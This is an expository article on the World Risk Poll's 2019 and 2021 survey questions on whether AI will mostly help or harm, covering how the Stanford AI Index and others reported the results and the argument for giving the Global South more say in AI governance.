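# The World Risk Poll's AI findings in the Stanford AI Index and the debate on AI governance

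## What the World Risk Poll asked about AI and what people answered

The World Risk Poll is a global survey of the dangers people worry about and the harm they have experienced. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity based in London, has run it with the polling company Gallup every two years since 2019. Most of the questions concern everyday hazards such as unsafe water, road accidents and violent crime. In 2019 and 2021, interviewers also asked people in more than 120 countries whether artificial intelligence (AI) would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country. Roughly four in ten expected help, three in ten expected harm, and most of the rest had no view. The Stanford AI Index, a yearly report of data on AI from Stanford University, later brought these answers to a much wider audience. People now cite them in arguments about whose opinions should count when governments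 and companies set rules for AI.

### How the poll works

Lloyd's Register Foundation started the poll to fill gaps in what governments and researchers know about risk. According to its *About the Poll*, the poll reaches places with little or no official safety data. Gallup asks the questions as one module of the Gallup World Poll, a longer survey it has conducted since 2005 in more than 150 countries and territories. The first wave, in 2019, covered 154,195 people in 142 countries. The second, in 2021, was smaller, with 125,911 people in 121 countries, because Covid-19 kept Gallup out of some places.

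Gallup interviews about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in most countries, and at least 3,000 in China and India. According to the methodology for the first wave (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2019), an interviewer working in person goes to an assigned starting point, turns right, tries every third household, and selects one resident at random. For telephone interviews, Gallup mostly dials random numbers. Both methods aim for a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of being chosen, so that the results can represent the whole country.

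Many surveys about AI use online panels, pools of internet users who have signed up to answer questions, so they leave out people who are offline. The World Risk Poll includes them. In 2021 only 63% of its respondents had used the internet in the previous month, and in Central and Western Africa the figure was 27%.

The samples also have weaknesses. For the 2021 poll, Gallup interviewed people by telephone in 69 countries and visited homes in 52 (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2022). It had switched from visits to calls in 36 countries since 2019, which made people without a phone harder to reach. The median response rate was 86% in Southern Africa, where all interviews took place in person, and 4% in Northern and Western Europe, where all took place by phone. Gallup weights its data to match each country's population by age, sex and, where it can, education. This corrects for having too few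 young people in a sample, for example, but not for any difference in outlook between people who take part and those who don't.

China needs a separate check because its population gives it a large share of any world total and Gallup has surveyed it in three different ways. In 2019 interviewers visited 3,709 people at home, leaving out Xinjiang and Tibet. In 2021 they called 3,500 people on mobile phones, leaving out only Tibet. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) documents an opt-in web sample for China in 2023 and 2025. The Chinese answers about AI are from 2019 and 2021, so they come from probability samples, though people were interviewed in person the first time and by phone the second.

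### The wording of the question

In 2019, interviewers asked whether each of three technologies would mostly help or mostly harm people in the country over the next 20 years. They asked first about genetically modified food, then about nuclear power for electricity, and last about AI, described as machines or robots that can think and make decisions. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) says in its full report that it chose the three because they could transform economies and provoke strong emotions.

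For 2021 the foundation dropped food and nuclear power and gave AI a question of its own. Interviewers first said that "there are machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", and that people often call these artificial intelligence. They then asked whether artificial intelligence would "mostly HELP or mostly HARM people in this country in the next 20 years". Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) shows that when respondents wanted to know what such machines were, interviewers had a script that offered no further definition: "Please think about how you understand this issue." Each person therefore answered about whatever they had in mind, which might have been a factory robot, a voice assistant or something from a film.

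Respondents could say they had no opinion, and interviewers could record "neither", but there was no code for "both". Someone who expected AI to both help and harm a great deal had to decide which effect would be larger or decline to choose.

The published versions also differ on who heard the invitation to say "no opinion". The questionnaire printed with the 2021 results includes it in the question, while the later list of questions puts it in the script for people who asked for clarification. This difference matters because inviting everyone to say "no opinion" usually increases the size of the undecided group.

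Finally, the AI question was no longer part of a list, but respondents still heard a related question first. In both versions, it came directly after a question about riding in a driverless car, a prospect most respondents disliked.

### The answers in 2021

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) found that 39% of people worldwide said AI would mostly help and 28% said it would mostly harm. Another 2% said neither, 22% had no opinion, and 8% did not know or refused to answer. The last two groups, counted together as undecided, made up 30%, slightly more than the share expecting harm.

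Answers differed widely between regions, which the world figure doesn't show. In the table below, "other answers" is 100% minus the help and harm shares, and the help-to-harm ratio is the help share divided by the harm share.

| Region | Mostly help (%) | Mostly harm (%) | Other answers (%) | Help-to-harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 57 | 13 | 30 | 4.4 |
| Northern/Western Europe | 48 | 27 | 25 | 1.8 |
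| Southern Europe | 44 | 35 | 21 | 1.3 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 43 | 26 | 31 | 1.7 |
| Eastern Europe | 38 | 27 | 35 | 1.4 |
| Northern America | 33 | 34 | 33 | 1.0 |
| Central Asia | 33 | 28 | 39 | 1.2 |
| Southeastern Asia | 33 | 27 | 40 | 1.2 |
| Middle East | 32 | 32 | 36 | 1.0 |
| Southern Asia | 31 | 36 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 30 | 34 | 36 | 0.9 |
| Central/Western Africa | 30 | 37 | 33 | 0.8 |
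| Southern Africa | 24 | 37 | 39 | 0.6 |
| Northern Africa | 23 | 33 | 44 | 0.7 |
| Eastern Africa | 22 | 51 | 27 | 0.4 |

Eastern Asia was the only region where a majority expected AI to help, and Eastern Africa the only one where a majority expected harm. People in South Korea were the most hopeful, with 70% expecting help and 15% harm. In Germany, 59% expected help and 20% harm. In the United States, 32% expected help and 34% harm, a difference within the margin of error of almost four points. In Tanzania, 62% expected harm, as did 57% in Kenya, and no more than a quarter in either country expected help.

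The world figure depends heavily on China, where 56% expected help and 13% harm. Gallup weights global results by population, so each Chinese respondent represents far more people than each Icelandic one. A comparison in the foundation's own analysis gives an idea of the effect, because it leaves out China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where Gallup could not ask about discrimination. Among people who had faced discrimination, 35% expected help and 35% harm. Among those who had not, 33% expected help and 32% harm, compared with an 11-point lead for help in the full sample.

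### What changed between 2019 and 2021

The world totals barely changed between the two waves. In the countries that took part in both, the share of people expecting AI to help went from 40% to 39%, and the share expecting harm went from 30% to 28%. In 2019, people were about as positive about AI as about nuclear power, and much more positive about AI than about genetically modified food, which 48% expected to be harmful.

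Regional answers changed more between 2019 and 2021 than the global figures did. In *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making*, Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020) found the most pessimism in 2019 in Latin America and the Caribbean (49% harm, 26% help) and in North America (47% harm, 41% help). Africa, which they treated as a single region, leaned towards help by 41% to 31%. Lloyd's Register Foundation named Southern Europe, Latin America and Northern America as the regions where people were most likely to expect harm that year. By 2021, all four African regions leaned towards harm, and the share expecting harm in Latin America had fallen by 15 points.

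Some Africans may have changed their minds, but the poll also changed. It covered 26 African countries, down from 39, and populous Ethiopia was among those missing. The question had new wording and new questions around it. The switch to telephone interviews explains little of the change in Africa, because Gallup still visited homes in 22 of the 26 countries.

Any effect of the question itself is easier to see in Northern America, where Gallup interviewed people by telephone in both years. The share there who chose neither help nor harm rose from 12% to about a third. It seems unlikely that so many Americans and Canadians stopped having an opinion about AI in two years, and the new question format is a more plausible cause. The format may have shifted answers in other regions too, so a ranking of regions based only on the 2021 wave deserves some caution.

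Answers in China changed less. Neudert and colleagues reported that in 2019, 59% of respondents there thought AI would help and 9% thought it would harm. The 2021 result was similar, even though the interviews had moved from face-to-face to mobile phone.

### Who was hopeful and who was wary

In 2021, women were less likely than men to expect help from AI (35% against 42%). They were only slightly more likely to expect harm (29% against 27%), so most of the gap came from more women being undecided.

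Internet access made a larger difference. Among people who had it, 44% expected AI to help and 26% expected it to harm. Among people without it, 28% expected AI to help and 32% expected it to harm. The gap remained when Lloyd's Register Foundation compared people with similar schooling. Of those with at most a primary education, 34% expected AI to help, but the figure was 43% among those with internet access.

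Answers differed about as sharply by religion. Among people who called religion important in their daily lives, 32% expected AI to help and 34% expected it to harm, compared with 48% and 21% among those who did not. Geography probably explains part of this difference, because Eastern Asia is the most hopeful region and only 17% of people there call religion important. But the pattern also appears within the United States, where 25% of more religious people expected AI to help, compared with 43% of the others.

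Globally, experience of discrimination had little connection with the balance of opinion on AI. In 16 countries, however, people who had faced discrimination were at least ten percentage points more likely than everyone else to expect harm. In Norway, Denmark and Sweden, three of the 16, between 21% and 26% of this group expected harm, compared with 11% to 15% of everyone else. Each country had about 1,000 interviews, so the groups compared can be small, and a few of the 16 gaps may be due to chance.

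Views also differed by occupation, at least in 2019. Neudert and colleagues found that more executives and officials expected AI to help than to harm (47% to 36%), while more construction and manufacturing workers expected harm than help (42% to 35%). Farmers and other agricultural workers were more hopeful than might be expected (38% help, 28% harm), but a third gave neither answer.

### Explanations for the pattern

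Nobody asked respondents for their reasons. The explanations in the foundation's 2022 report are interpretations based on how answers vary between groups and on earlier research into other technologies.

One explanation is economic. People in countries that develop AI stand to gain from the growth it brings, the argument goes, while countries that adopt it late are only customers and may notice the disruption more than the benefits. Workers with less education may also fear that machines will take their jobs. This explanation fits South Korea and China well but not the United States, which leads in AI and was evenly split. It also does little to explain Iceland, which was among the ten countries where "help" led "harm" by the widest margin.

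The foundation suggests that many Americans are uneasy about the idea of a thinking machine for religious reasons, as they have been about stem cell research. It attributes the effect of internet access to familiarity, since people who talk to an assistant on their phone may grow more comfortable with AI in general. For the Scandinavian countries, it points to public debate about biased algorithms, including a Danish entrepreneur's widely shared complaint in 2019 that his Apple credit card gave him 20 times his wife's limit. Regulators later cleared the companies of wrongdoing.

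According to the report on the first wave, more people expected AI to do harm in countries where fewer people trusted scientists. This correlation is between countries, so it does not show whether the people who distrust scientists are the same people who expect harm.

### Self-driving cars

The 2021 poll also asked about one specific use of AI, self-driving cars. It asked respondents to imagine that computers could drive cars within a few years, and to say whether they would feel safe riding in one without a human driver. Only 27% said yes, and 65% said no. No country had a higher share of yes answers than Denmark, at 45%.

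People were much more wary of self-driving cars than of AI in general. For example, 54% of Danes expected AI to help their country, but fewer than half would feel safe in a self-driving car. The two questions measure different things, since someone can think AI is good for the country and still not want to ride in a car it drives.

The undecided share was also lower for self-driving cars (8%) than for AI in general (30%). One reason may be that a car is easier to picture than AI. Another is that the question about cars did not offer "no opinion" as an answer.

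### No AI question since 2021

Gallup finished its interviews for the second wave in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The poll has not asked about AI since. The 2023 and 2025 questionnaires listed by Lloyd's Register Foundation contain no questions about AI or self-driving cars. A note beside the 2019 question suggests that the AI item was asked again in 2023, but the 2023 questionnaire does not include it, so the note looks like an error. The methodology for the 2026 report series mentions AI only as a topic that earlier waves had added. The newest World Risk Poll figures on AI therefore predate ChatGPT and come from answers to a question about machines and robots.

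## The Stanford AI Index, the press and the claim that the world is ambivalent

The Stanford AI Index added a chapter on public opinion in 2023, and about two pages of it came from the World Risk Poll. The data website Our World in Data, the infographics company Visual Capitalist and the press used the same 2021 results. These sources reproduced most of the percentages correctly but conveyed their meaning less accurately. The claim that the world is ambivalent about AI, for example, goes beyond what interviewers asked.

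### The 2023 chapter

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the index. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2023) relies on three surveys for the views of the general public: the World Risk Poll, an international survey by the polling company Ipsos, and a survey of Americans by the Pew Research Center. The World Risk Poll's results appear in three charts under the heading "AI: Harm or Help?" The first gives the share of people who chose each answer, for the whole world and for women and men separately. The second ranks 15 regions by help-to-harm ratio. The third covers self-driving cars.

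Two of the chapter's opening highlights also use the poll. One, that men are more likely than women to think AI will mostly help, is correct and matches what Ipsos found with other questions. The other is that people "across the world and especially America" remain unconvinced by self-driving cars. Stanford HAI compares the 27% of people worldwide who would feel safe in such a car with the 26% of Americans who told Pew that driverless passenger vehicles were a good idea for society. The questions differ, and a one-point gap is no evidence that Americans are especially doubtful. The highlight also describes the 27% as people who "reported feeling safe", although the interviewers had asked them to imagine a ride.

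Stanford HAI's chapter quotes the question about help and harm but leaves out the opening sentence about thinking machines and robots. Without that sentence, someone reading the chapter in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, could easily have pictured a chatbot.

The appendix omits the survey method "for brevity", as it does for Ipsos and Pew, and refers readers to the original reports. Readers therefore can't learn from the chapter that the World Risk Poll included people who are offline.

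The chapter has no country results from the poll either, though it ranks 28 countries using Ipsos data. Its first highlight is that Chinese respondents are among the most positive about AI products and Americans among the least. The World Risk Poll could have provided an independent check on that contrast, since it found that 56% of people in China expected AI to help, compared with 32% in the United States.

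Stanford HAI also regrets that few surveys have asked the same groups the same questions about AI over time. It doesn't mention that the poll had asked about AI in 2019 too. Changes to the question make that comparison imperfect, but it would have shown readers that the world totals had hardly changed.

### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

According to the text of the 2023 chapter, people in Eastern Asia, Northern/Western Europe and Southern Europe are the most likely to believe that AI will mostly help rather than mostly harm. But in the chart on the same page, Southern Europe ranks fifth, with a help-to-harm ratio of 1.3, behind Australia and New Zealand (1.7) and Eastern Europe (1.4).

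The error probably comes from the original report. Lloyd's Register Foundation sorted its regional chart by the share of people who expected AI to help, which put Southern Europe third with 44%, just ahead of Australia and New Zealand with 43%. But many more people in Southern Europe expected AI to cause harm (35% against 26%). Stanford HAI re-sorted the regions in its own chart by the ratio of help to harm, but seems to have kept the old order in the text.

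Both measures are valid. The help share shows how common optimism is, while the ratio compares the number of optimists with the number of pessimists and leaves out everyone else. Southern Europe (1.3) and Central Asia (1.2) look almost the same on the chart, but 21% of people in Southern Europe chose neither help nor harm, compared with 39% in Central Asia.

Stanford HAI lists Northern Africa among the three most pessimistic regions, which is correct by the ratio of people who expected help to people who expected harm (0.7). But only 33% of people there expected harm, slightly fewer than in Southern Europe, which Stanford HAI lists on the same page among the three most hopeful regions. Northern Africa's ratio is low because few people expected help (23%), while 44% gave some other answer.

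A bar chart of ratios also makes pessimism look milder than optimism, because pessimistic regions fall between 0 and 1 while optimistic ones can take any value above 1. In Northern/Western Europe, 1.8 people expected help for each person who expected harm, so the bar ends 0.8 above the balance point of 1. Opinion was more lopsided in Eastern Africa, where 2.3 people expected harm for each person who expected help, but the ratio there is 0.4, so the bar ends only 0.6 below 1. Subtracting one share from the other avoids this problem. Help then leads by 21 points in Northern/Western Europe, and harm leads by 29 points in Eastern Africa.

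### The poll's disappearance from the index

The World Risk Poll does not appear in Stanford HAI's chapter *Public Opinion* (2024), which uses a newer Ipsos survey of 22,816 adults in 31 countries, a University of Toronto survey of 21 countries, and Pew's surveys of Americans.

The World Risk Poll is also absent from the 2025 edition. *Public Opinion* (Capstick, 2025) again uses Ipsos data, this time covering 32 countries. It also uses American Automobile Association data on self-driving cars and a study of about 1,000 local policymakers in the United States.

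Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) lists six sources: Ipsos, Pew, a global survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, CHIP50 (a survey of US states), LEAP (a forecasting survey), and a survey by Elon University. The World Risk Poll is not among them.

The most likely reason is that the poll had asked no questions about AI since 2021. Ipsos and the automobile association repeat their questions every year, so the index can now follow changes in opinion. Capstick reports that the share of Americans afraid of self-driving cars rose from 54% in 2021 to 68% in 2023 and then fell to 61% in 2025. The World Risk Poll could not have shown these changes because it asked about self-driving cars only once.

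The index lost geographic coverage in exchange. The poll covered 121 countries, 26 of them in Africa. South Africa is the only African country in the Ipsos data that the 2024 and 2025 chapters use, and the Toronto survey added Kenya. The 2023 edition therefore has by far the broadest data on world opinion, but also the oldest.

### Our World in Data, an infographic and the press

Our World in Data (2023) also turned the poll's answers into indicators that anyone can chart by region, sex, age, income and education, and it still maintains them. The site combines "don't have an opinion" and "don't know" into a separate indicator, so users can see the undecided answers that the ratio leaves out.

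The site shortens the question to whether AI will "help or harm people in the next 20 years", dropping the words "in this country". A Kenyan who expected AI to enrich American companies and put Kenyans out of work could reasonably have answered "mostly harm" to the original question and hesitated over the short one. The site also puts 2019 and 2021 in one series under this wording, so users get no warning that the question changed between the waves.

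Lloyd's Register Foundation sponsored Visual Capitalist's infographic *World Risk Poll* and invites people to reuse it. In *Will AI help or harm us?*, the foundation explains that the graphic places countries on a scale from most sceptical to most optimistic according to their ratio. Visual Capitalist reports a ratio of 0.9 for the United States and calls this scepticism, although the difference between the two underlying percentages is within the margin of error. For China it reports 4.5, while the published percentages give 4.3. Rounding can explain this gap, because even a small change in a denominator as low as 13% shifts the ratio noticeably.

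The infographic also contains an error. Among all respondents, 27% would be comfortable in a self-driving car. Visual Capitalist instead applies that figure to the 39% who expect AI to help, writing that only 27% "of those people" would be comfortable, which would be about one person in ten worldwide.

Another heading in the infographic is about why AI is "so polarizing". Polarisation normally means that people hold strong opposing views, but the poll did not measure how strongly people felt. It counted someone who leaned slightly towards expecting harm the same as someone who dreads AI.

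The foundation's own publicity has similar problems. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* opens with the 28% who expected harm, then says that "only" 39% expected help. "Split" describes those numbers fairly, but "trust" is less accurate because nobody asked respondents about it. A person can expect a machine to put people out of work precisely because they trust it to do its job well.

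The same release refers to "clear majorities" expecting harm in Southern Asia and the African regions. Only Eastern Africa had a majority, and it was narrow, at 51%. In the other regions, between 33% and 37% of people expected harm, which was more than the share who expected help. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* more accurately describes people in poorer countries as "more likely" to expect harm.

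News coverage of the self-driving results followed another release, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Majority of world's population feel self-driving cars are unsafe*. In South Africa, BusinessLIVE (2022) reported the 27% and 65% figures correctly and contrasted them with the fact that every second new car launched in the country had "an autonomous driving mode". But the poll had asked about a car with no human driver, which is a much bigger step than using a driving mode with someone at the wheel. The figures were also global, so they did not measure the views of South African drivers in particular.

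Newer American data suggest that this finding still holds. In Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. adults say they would be uncomfortable*, from February 2026, 71% of adults said they would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car.

### Whether "ambivalent" is the right word

Opinion about AI is divided, with 39% expecting help, 28% expecting harm and 30% undecided. "Ambivalent" is a natural word for this split, but a population can be evenly divided without containing anyone who is ambivalent in the strict sense of having hopes and fears about the same thing at the same time.

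There is good reason to think that many people are ambivalent. The word "mostly" in the poll's question implies that AI will both help and harm, so a person who answered "mostly help" may still have expected a fair amount of harm. When surveys allow a mixed answer, many people choose it. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of American and British surveys by the think tank Brookings, cites one from January 2023 in which 46% of Americans expected AI to do equal amounts of harm and good, more than chose any other answer.

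Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that 59% of people in the 2025 Ipsos survey agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% agreed that these products make them nervous. Because those shares add up to 111%, at least 11% of people must have agreed with both statements, and the true overlap could be much larger. In Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), 56% of people under 35 across 32 countries were excited about AI and 52% were nervous, so at least 8% were both.

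None of this evidence comes from the World Risk Poll, and the poll could not have produced it. Two countries could each have 40% of people answering "help", 30% answering "harm" and 30% undecided. In the first, the optimists might see no dangers, the pessimists no benefits, and the rest might never have thought about AI. In the second, everybody might expect both large benefits and large dangers, and disagree only about which will be slightly greater. Everyone in the second country would be ambivalent and nobody in the first would be, but the poll results would not show this difference.

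Some of the undecided probably had mixed feelings, which interviewers could not record because they had no code for "both". But unfamiliarity with AI explains at least some of the undecided answers. Lloyd's Register Foundation found that 15% of people without internet access did not know or refused to answer, compared with 5% of people with access. The share saying they had no opinion was almost the same in both groups (23% and 22%). People who have never been online are more likely to lack information about AI than to be weighing up its merits.

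The comments published with the results show how easily disagreement between people can be mistaken for ambivalence within each person. In the "split on its trust" release from Lloyd's Register Foundation, Aidan Peppin of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says that many people see hope and opportunity in data and AI, and that privacy is a major concern for many. Both statements are reasonable, but the people who see opportunity may not be the same people who worry about privacy.

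The 2023 AI Index contains a better test of ambivalence a page after the poll's results. Pew asked 10,260 Americans how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, with "equally concerned and excited" as one possible answer. 45% chose it, while 37% were more concerned than excited and 18% were more excited than concerned. The chapter dates the survey to 2022, when Pew published it, but the 2024 edition dates the responses to 2021, the same year as the World Risk Poll.

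In the poll, Americans split almost evenly between "mostly help", "mostly harm" and all other responses. Those figures could not show that a mixed answer would be the most common when people were offered one, as it was in Pew's survey. Pew asked about feelings and the poll about effects on the country over the next 20 years, but the comparison still suggests that many of the Americans who told Gallup "mostly help" or "mostly harm" had mixed feelings.

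Pew's 45% can include people who don't care much, since somebody who is barely excited and barely concerned can truthfully say "equally". The figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on ambivalence in the strong sense.

According to Stanford HAI's 2024 chapter, the share of Americans who were equally concerned and excited about AI fell from 46% in 2022 to 36% in 2023, while the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52%. Pew carried out the first of those surveys in December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so the shift came as the chatbot was becoming widely known. Many Americans seem to have had mixed feelings at first and then become more worried than excited.

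Until recently this evidence was mostly American and British, which is a poor basis for a claim about the world. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) has since measured concern and excitement in 25 countries, including some in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. It found more people concerned than excited. A survey of this kind is a better source than the World Risk Poll on whether people have mixed feelings.

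### The world without China

"Divided" describes the poll's results better than "ambivalent", but it also needs qualifying. Worldwide, "help" led "harm" by 11 points, and much of that lead came from China. Lloyd's Register Foundation acknowledges in a footnote that China's population "has a major effect on global-level results". The lead almost disappears in the Foundation's breakdown by experience of discrimination, which excludes China and two much smaller countries.

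A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The world figure is an average of China and everywhere else, weighted by population. Suppose that people in China made up a fifth of the adults the poll represents, close to their share of the world's population aged 15 and over. Since 56% of them expected help, the share elsewhere, *h*, must satisfy 39 = 0.2 × 56 + 0.8 × *h*, so *h* is about 35%. The same calculation for harm, starting from 28% worldwide and 13% in China, gives about 32%.

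The result depends on the weight given to China, which could be somewhat higher than a fifth because Gallup did not reach some populous countries in 2021.

| China's assumed share of adults | Help elsewhere (%) | Harm elsewhere (%) | Lead for help (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 35 | 31 | 4 |
| 20% | 35 | 32 | 3 |
| 22% | 34 | 32 | 2 |
| 25% | 33 | 33 | 0 |

Rounding in the published figures could move each lead by a point or two. Even so, under any plausible weight the lead outside China is less than half the headline lead of 11 points, and about a third of people gave neither answer.

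A world average ought to include China, so this doesn't make the 39% wrong. But quoting the figure as evidence of how people feel in Africa, Latin America or Southern Asia makes those regions sound more hopeful than they were.

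## The argument that AI governance should reflect the views of the Global South

In the World Risk Poll, the regions most likely to expect harm from AI were mostly poor, while several of the countries that develop it were among the most hopeful. This pattern can support an argument for giving the Global South more influence over how the world governs AI. (The term loosely means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.) Lloyd's Register Foundation makes a more modest case, for better regulation, local involvement and wider internet access. The argument for more influence rests mainly on grounds other than the poll, and few policy publications have used the poll's AI results.

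### What the foundation recommends

In the preface to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *A Digital World* (2022), chief executive Ruth Boumphrey writes that technology often advances faster than regulation and people's understanding, and that existing inequities can grow as a result. She wants policymakers to close regulatory gaps and ensure equitable access. The foundation cites UN figures showing that 71% of countries had data protection laws, but only 48% of the least developed countries did.

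More specifically, the foundation advises policymakers to work with ethics experts, industry and local stakeholders on rules that protect vulnerable groups and still let them benefit from AI. It also wants policymakers to bring the internet to people who lack it, especially women with little schooling in low-income countries. In Southern Asia, only 10% of women with at most a primary education had been online in the previous month. Across low-income countries, the share of people online rose only from 20% to 22% between 2019 and 2021.

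Lloyd's Register Foundation warns that groups who hesitate to use digital technology risk falling further behind those who use it for education and work. When the foundation publicised the poll's results, Sarah Cumbers, then its director of evidence and insight, said that without managing "the public understanding of risk", we may fail to introduce AI in a way that most people accept. She also urged governments and innovators to engage with vulnerable communities and address their concerns.

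These aims can conflict. If a community's concerns are well founded, the right response may be to change the technology or keep it out, rather than to improve the community's understanding of it. The foundation doesn't discuss whether a wary public should be able to refuse AI. It also doesn't ask for more seats for poorer countries in international bodies, so the argument about the Global South goes further than the foundation does.

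### Whether people see AI as discriminatory

Lloyd's Register Foundation also reports that 35% of people in low-income countries and 34% in lower-middle-income countries expected AI to do mostly harm, compared with 28% worldwide. The Foundation suggests that people in some countries may see AI as "reinforcing and amplifying existing global biases and discriminatory power structures". Cumbers adds that policymakers and businesses should build and regulate AI in ways that counter bias.

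This is plausible, but the pollsters did not ask respondents whether they saw AI that way. Worldwide, experience of discrimination had little connection with the balance of opinion on AI. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People who have experienced discrimination have stronger views on AI* lists the 16 countries where people who had faced discrimination were much more likely to expect harm. Only three are African: Mauritius, Morocco and South Africa. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, where most respondents expected harm, are not on the list.

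Gallup asked about discrimination over skin colour, ethnic group or gender, which people mostly experience in their own country. This differs from unfairness in global power structures, since someone who has never faced discrimination at home may still think that the world economy treats their country unfairly. The foundation's suggestion is therefore a hypothesis, and an open question about people's reasons would be a simple way to test it.

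### Who has used the AI results

The fullest review of public opinion to cite the poll's AI results is *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. It quotes the poll's figures for North America, Europe and East Asia to show how views differ between regions. It also describes a shift towards more positive views in Northern and Western Europe between the two waves, but does not mention that the question had changed. The review concentrates on North America and Europe, and calls the Global South "starkly underrepresented" in surveys about AI. The World Risk Poll is one of the few surveys that could help to fill that gap.

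Two other publications make the general case for listening to the public but don't use the poll. The 2025 Brookings article, by the same team, warns that governance risks losing legitimacy if it ignores what people think. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), written for policymakers around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit, acknowledges that its evidence is mostly British and that Western views are over-represented. It leaves out the poll, although the institute's own Aidan Peppin had praised the results as "valuable evidence" when Lloyd's Register Foundation released them.

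One policy project applies the AI results to part of the Global South. In *Artificial Intelligence in Southeast Asia*, a University of Cambridge article, Roupakia (2024) reports that 36% of men and 30% of women in the region expected AI to help, compared with 42% and 35% worldwide. Roupakia calls this outlook "cautious or uncertain" and concludes that the region needs more research into risks. "Uncertain" is more accurate than "cautious" because more people there expected help than harm, and many chose neither. The article also presents these 2021 figures alongside a description of the poll's 2024 edition, which makes them look newer than they are.

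Roupakia's article introduces a project that planned policy briefs on AI regulation, cross-border data, industrial policy and workplace risks. Lloyd's Register Foundation funded the project, so it is weak evidence that policymakers have independently found the AI results useful.

Clear examples of international bodies using the poll's AI results are hard to find. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is the closest partner. *Alone Together* (2026), a Lloyd's Register Foundation report on climate change, thanks four members of UNDP's Human Development Report Office by name. In the foundation's *Global concern about climate change reaches record high*, the office's director, Pedro Conceição, comments that people care more about the climate than they believe others do. His comment draws on the poll, but not on its questions about AI.

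UNDP commissioned its own survey for its 2025 Human Development Report, which was about AI. The *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) covers 21 countries with 63% of the world's population. According to UNDP's *AI in the Eyes of the World*, interviewers telephoned about 1,000 people in each country, except in Germany and the United States, where people answered online. The interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2025, so UNDP could ask about AI as people knew it after ChatGPT's release.

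The UN Global Risk Report is also based on a separate survey of more than 1,100 people in 136 countries. According to the think tank IISD, respondents placed harmful outcomes of AI among the important risks for which the world is least prepared. The respondents came from governments, industry, civil society and universities, so the survey does not measure the general public's views.

### The argument in steps

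The case for giving the Global South more influence can be set out as four claims:

1. People in the Global South are more likely than others to expect AI to harm their countries.
2. People whose lives a technology will change should have a say in the rules for it.
3. The institutions that now shape the rules for AI give people in the Global South too little say.
4. Those institutions should therefore change.

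The poll is relevant only to the claim about expectations, which it supports with qualifications. Even in low-income countries, about two thirds of people did not say that AI would mostly cause harm. Views also vary within the Global South, which by most definitions includes China, where respondents were among the most hopeful in the poll.

The idea that affected people should have a say is a moral principle, and no survey could prove or disprove it. The Ada Lovelace Institute was founded on a version of this principle, which holds that decisions about AI are not legitimate without the views of the people AI affects most. Peppin gives a more practical reason. He thinks how people experience and perceive AI is a strong signal of whether it is working for them.

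If AI governance should reflect the views of the Global South, it should reflect people's hopes as well as their worries. The Star's *Developing nations expect AI productivity boost soon, UN finds* (2025) reports that about 70% of people in countries with low and medium human development told UNDP's interviewers they expected AI to raise productivity. People with those hopes have the same claim to influence as people who are worried, and might use it to demand faster access to AI. The argument for including the Global South therefore doesn't depend on people there expecting harm.

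People's expectations matter more for what their representatives should ask for once they have a seat, but the poll gives little guidance on this. It had no questions about regulation, who should make decisions, or why people expected harm. A Tanzanian who fears for her job might want slower adoption, retraining, or a Tanzanian AI industry, while one who fears state surveillance might want limits on her own government. Other surveys have included questions about regulation. The Brookings article cites one from October 2022 in which 71% of people in several countries disagreed that "AI regulation is not needed".

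### Representation at the UN and the AI summits

The evidence that poorer countries have too little say in AI governance comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General. The report looked at seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries, all of them rich, belonged to every initiative, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none.

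In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two forums with wider membership, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue is open to all member states, and its first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The resolution calls for geographical balance on the panel and allows no more than two members of the same nationality. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 despite objections from the United States. The forums give poorer countries a voice in the discussion, but neither can make binding rules, so these countries have gained no direct power over the companies that build AI.

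The AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 have also given the Global South a larger role. India co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025 and a year later hosted the next one in New Delhi, the first in a developing country. As host, India used its influence over the agenda to put more emphasis on development and access than Britain had. But hosting a summit gives a government no authority over the leading AI companies, most of which are in the United States and China.

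### Objections and replies

One reason to discount the poll's pessimism is that many respondents knew little about AI. *A Digital World*, Lloyd's Register Foundation's own online summary of the results, suggests that familiarity may build confidence. If so, the worry might fade as people gain experience, and long-term rules should not depend on it.

People with internet access were more hopeful about AI, but regional opinion followed internet use less closely. Internet use was similarly low in Eastern Africa (29%), Central and Western Africa (27%) and Southern Asia (31%), yet a majority expected harm in Eastern Africa, compared with just over a third in the other two regions. In Northern America, where 93% were online, opinion was evenly split.

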